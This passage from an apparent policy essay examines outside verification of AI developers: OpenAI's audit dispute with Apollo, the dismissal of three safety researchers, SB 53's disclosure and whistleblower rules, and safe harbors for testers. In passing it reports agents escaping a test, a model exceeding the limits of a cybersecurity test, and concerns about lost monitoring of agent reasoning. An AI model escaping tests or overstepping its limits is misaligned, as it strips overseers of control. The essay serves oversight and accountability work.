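Critics were disappointed. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the assessors seemed to be allowed to talk to employees, and that none could read OpenAI's internal messages. The NPR story, carried by Boise State Public Radio as *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), also includes OpenAI's reply. The company said that no standards exist yet for this kind of work, that assessors can ask to speak to more people, and that it expects to deepen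 the relationships over time.

The argument sharpened in early December, when Alex Meinke, Apollo's head of research, wrote that OpenAI was treating part of one model's training as Apollo's whole scope. Mark Chen, OpenAI's research chief, said Meinke had misrepresented the access on offer, which included OpenAI's largest training run so far, and that Apollo could ask for more. He was also disappointed that Meinke had tried to influence the decision publicly during the talks. Infobae's *OpenAI y Apollo Research en disputa por el alcance de la auditoría* (2026) notes that neither side has named a specific request OpenAI refused.

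That makes it hard to say who is right. Nightingale predicts that Apollo will probably have to report that it couldn't reach a conclusion, which would be a disappointing result for 24 person-months of skilled work. Six people working full-time for four months would cost about $580,000 at the $150 an hour that METR assumed in another study. OpenAI could easily pay many times that, so if the pilot fails, the reason will almost certainly be a lack of evidence rather than a lack of money.

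The public knows about the dispute partly because Apollo had insisted on the right to explain the limits of its work. Such a right can't force a developer to share information, but it makes withholding it more embarrassing.

### Three dismissals at OpenAI

Evaluators also depend on employees who will talk to them. Around the start of October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. Two of them had helped investigate the Hugging Face attack, and Korbak had been METR's main technical contact.

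Korbak says OpenAI told him it fired him over how he had communicated with METR, but gave no details and put nothing in writing. The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026) quotes his reply that "talking to METR was my job". He believes the real reason was his warnings that OpenAI was losing the ability to monitor its agents' reasoning. Balesni says OpenAI told him he had been speaking too much to outside safety organisations. He denies sharing any intellectual property, and in KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) he calls the stated reason a pretext.

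OpenAI says an investigation found violations of clear policies on handling sensitive information. According to its statement in ETV Bharat's *Parted Ways For 'Breach Of Trust'* (2026), the breach of trust went beyond what the three had described, and the decision had nothing to do with raising safety concerns. It also said it was still finalising contracts with outside assessors, and it announced them five weeks later.

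OpenAI hasn't published its evidence, so an outsider can't tell which account is correct. OpenAI expressly prohibits retaliation in its policy on raising concerns. AIWI, a group that supports whistleblowers in AI, has called the policy the most comprehensive public commitment of its kind from a leading developer. The researchers complain that OpenAI didn't honour that commitment.

Even if OpenAI's account is right, its remaining employees have learned that talking to an evaluator can be risky, but not exactly what the three did wrong. Some will tell evaluators less as a result. The lists of approved employees that OpenAI introduced in November might reassure staff by making clear which conversations it allows, but they also let OpenAI choose which employees evaluators can talk to.

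### Publishing the evidence instead

A developer could avoid some of these negotiations by publishing more of its methods and evidence, so that verifiers don't need to spend weeks asking for them. When METR reviewed Anthropic's argument about automated research, it also used material that wasn't public. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* lists answers to more than two dozen questions, a draft of Anthropic's internal review, and five passages missing from the public version of Anthropic's report. Anyone else who wanted to check the same argument would have had to ask Anthropic for this material again.

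Disclosure by developers eases the shortages of both staff and access. Suppose a check takes 400 hours, and staff spend 250 of them finding out what the developer did. If the developer published those details, staff who could do 8 checks a year could do 21. Checks that need private evidence would still require permission from five developers, but the remaining staff could test claims from the published record without permission.

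Publishing incidents has a similar effect. If a developer explains how its agents escaped from a test, other developers can look for the same weakness, and verifiers can add it to their tests. There may be many incidents to learn from. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI in November, and ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that he described the Hugging Face attack as one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control".

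Someone still has to read what developers publish. If each of the roughly 1,300 transcripts from the Hugging Face attack took a person two hours to read, reading them all once would take 2,600 hours and cost $390,000 at $150 an hour, even if the transcripts were free to download. Disclosure makes checking cheaper but doesn't solve the free-rider problem, because each possible reader might still wait for another to do it.

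### What California requires

California's SB 53, which Governor Newsom signed in September 2025, requires some disclosure. It applies to developers that use more than 10²⁶ calculations to train a model, and its strictest requirements apply to those with annual revenue above $500 million. These large developers must publish a safety framework and follow it. When they release a new model, they must also publish a summary of their catastrophic risk assessments and the extent to which outside evaluators were involved.

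Developers have to report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days. If an incident poses an imminent danger of death or serious injury, they have to tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours. Large developers must also send the office regular summaries of the risks from models they use internally. Violations can cost up to $1 million each. The incident reports go to officials, not the public, so other developers and verifiers will learn only what is in the state's anonymised yearly summaries.

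The law also protects employees who work on these risks if they report a serious danger to the attorney general, a federal authority, or certain people inside the company. It doesn't cover reports to outside evaluators, so an employee who took the same concern to METR would have to rely on another law or the developer's goodwill.

SB 53 followed the *California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, which a group of experts wrote at Newsom's request and published in June 2025. The group recommended more transparency, incident reporting, whistleblower protections, and a "safe harbor" for outsiders who test models in good faith. SB 53 covers the first three but contains no safe harbor.

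Outside testers need protection from retaliation because they often have to break a developer's rules to do their work. To find out whether a model will help with a crime, a researcher has to ask it to, and the developer may close her account or threaten to sue. In 2024, Shayne Longpre and colleagues proposed that developers promise not to take either step against researchers who follow rules on privacy and responsible disclosure. More than 350 people signed an open letter supporting the proposal.

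Software testers already have some protection of this kind. In 2022 the US Justice Department told prosecutors not to charge people under the main federal hacking law for good-faith research into security flaws. But that policy doesn't bind private companies, and asking a chatbot for bomb-making instructions may not count as looking for a security flaw. A safe harbor would cost the public almost nothing and let many people do small checks without an invitation, but it wouldn't give them access to unreleased models or internal records.

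### What developers disclose now

The best-known measure of disclosure is the Foundation Model Transparency Index, from Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models. It gives developers one point for each of 100 items of information they disclose. The average score fell from 58 in 2024 to 40 in 2025, but both the items and the set of companies changed between the two editions, so the fall doesn't necessarily mean developers became more secretive. In 2025, IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney each scored 14.

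The items are also only partly about safety. Stanford CRFM's *OpenAI Transparency Report*, for example, gives OpenAI a point for naming the program it uses to collect web pages and none for the question about its largest public sources of training data. Neither answer would help a verifier much to decide whether a model could attack a power grid. The scores predate SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, so the next edition should give some idea of whether the law has made a difference.

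### Reasons to keep some things private

Developers have real trade secrets, and a rule requiring them to publish every detail of training would give competitors years of expensive research. Anthropic's approach handles this reasonably well for one evaluator, which can see most of the evidence and say when a redaction matters. The public then has to trust that evaluator, because nobody else can repeat the work. SB 53 also lets developers redact information to protect trade secrets and security, but they must describe what kind of information they removed and why, as far as those concerns allow.

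Giving evaluators access creates security risks. OpenAI (2026) disclosed in August that two outside partners had found incidents in which a model went beyond the intended limits of a cybersecurity test. The theft of METR's API key, which came to light the same month, shows that evaluators can also lose control of what developers give them. Having evaluators work on the developer's own computers reduces the risk of leaks but makes them more dependent on the company they are checking.

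Developers may also publish only what suits them. Suppose a model has a 50% chance of passing a test each time. A developer that runs the test five times and reports only the best result has a 97% chance of getting a pass to publish. Requiring developers to list every test they have run would correct this, but a longer report wouldn't. Transluce applies the same idea to access by promising to publish which requests OpenAI granted or declined.

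The hardest objection is that developers can also free-ride on each other. Suppose each of five developers has a testing method it could publish. Publishing would cost it $4 million in lost advantage and give each rival $3 million in benefits, so none of them publishes. If a law made all five publish, each would lose $4 million but gain $12 million from the others' methods.

The calculation looks worse before anyone has invented the methods. If a method costs $10 million to develop and is worth $12 million to a developer that keeps it secret, the developer will go ahead. If it must publish the method, which is then worth only $8 million to it, it does better to wait for other developers to invent one. A law could reduce the problem by letting developers keep a new method private for a year or so, while requiring them to publish results and incidents at once. Governments could also pay for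 shared methods, as Britain did with Inspect.
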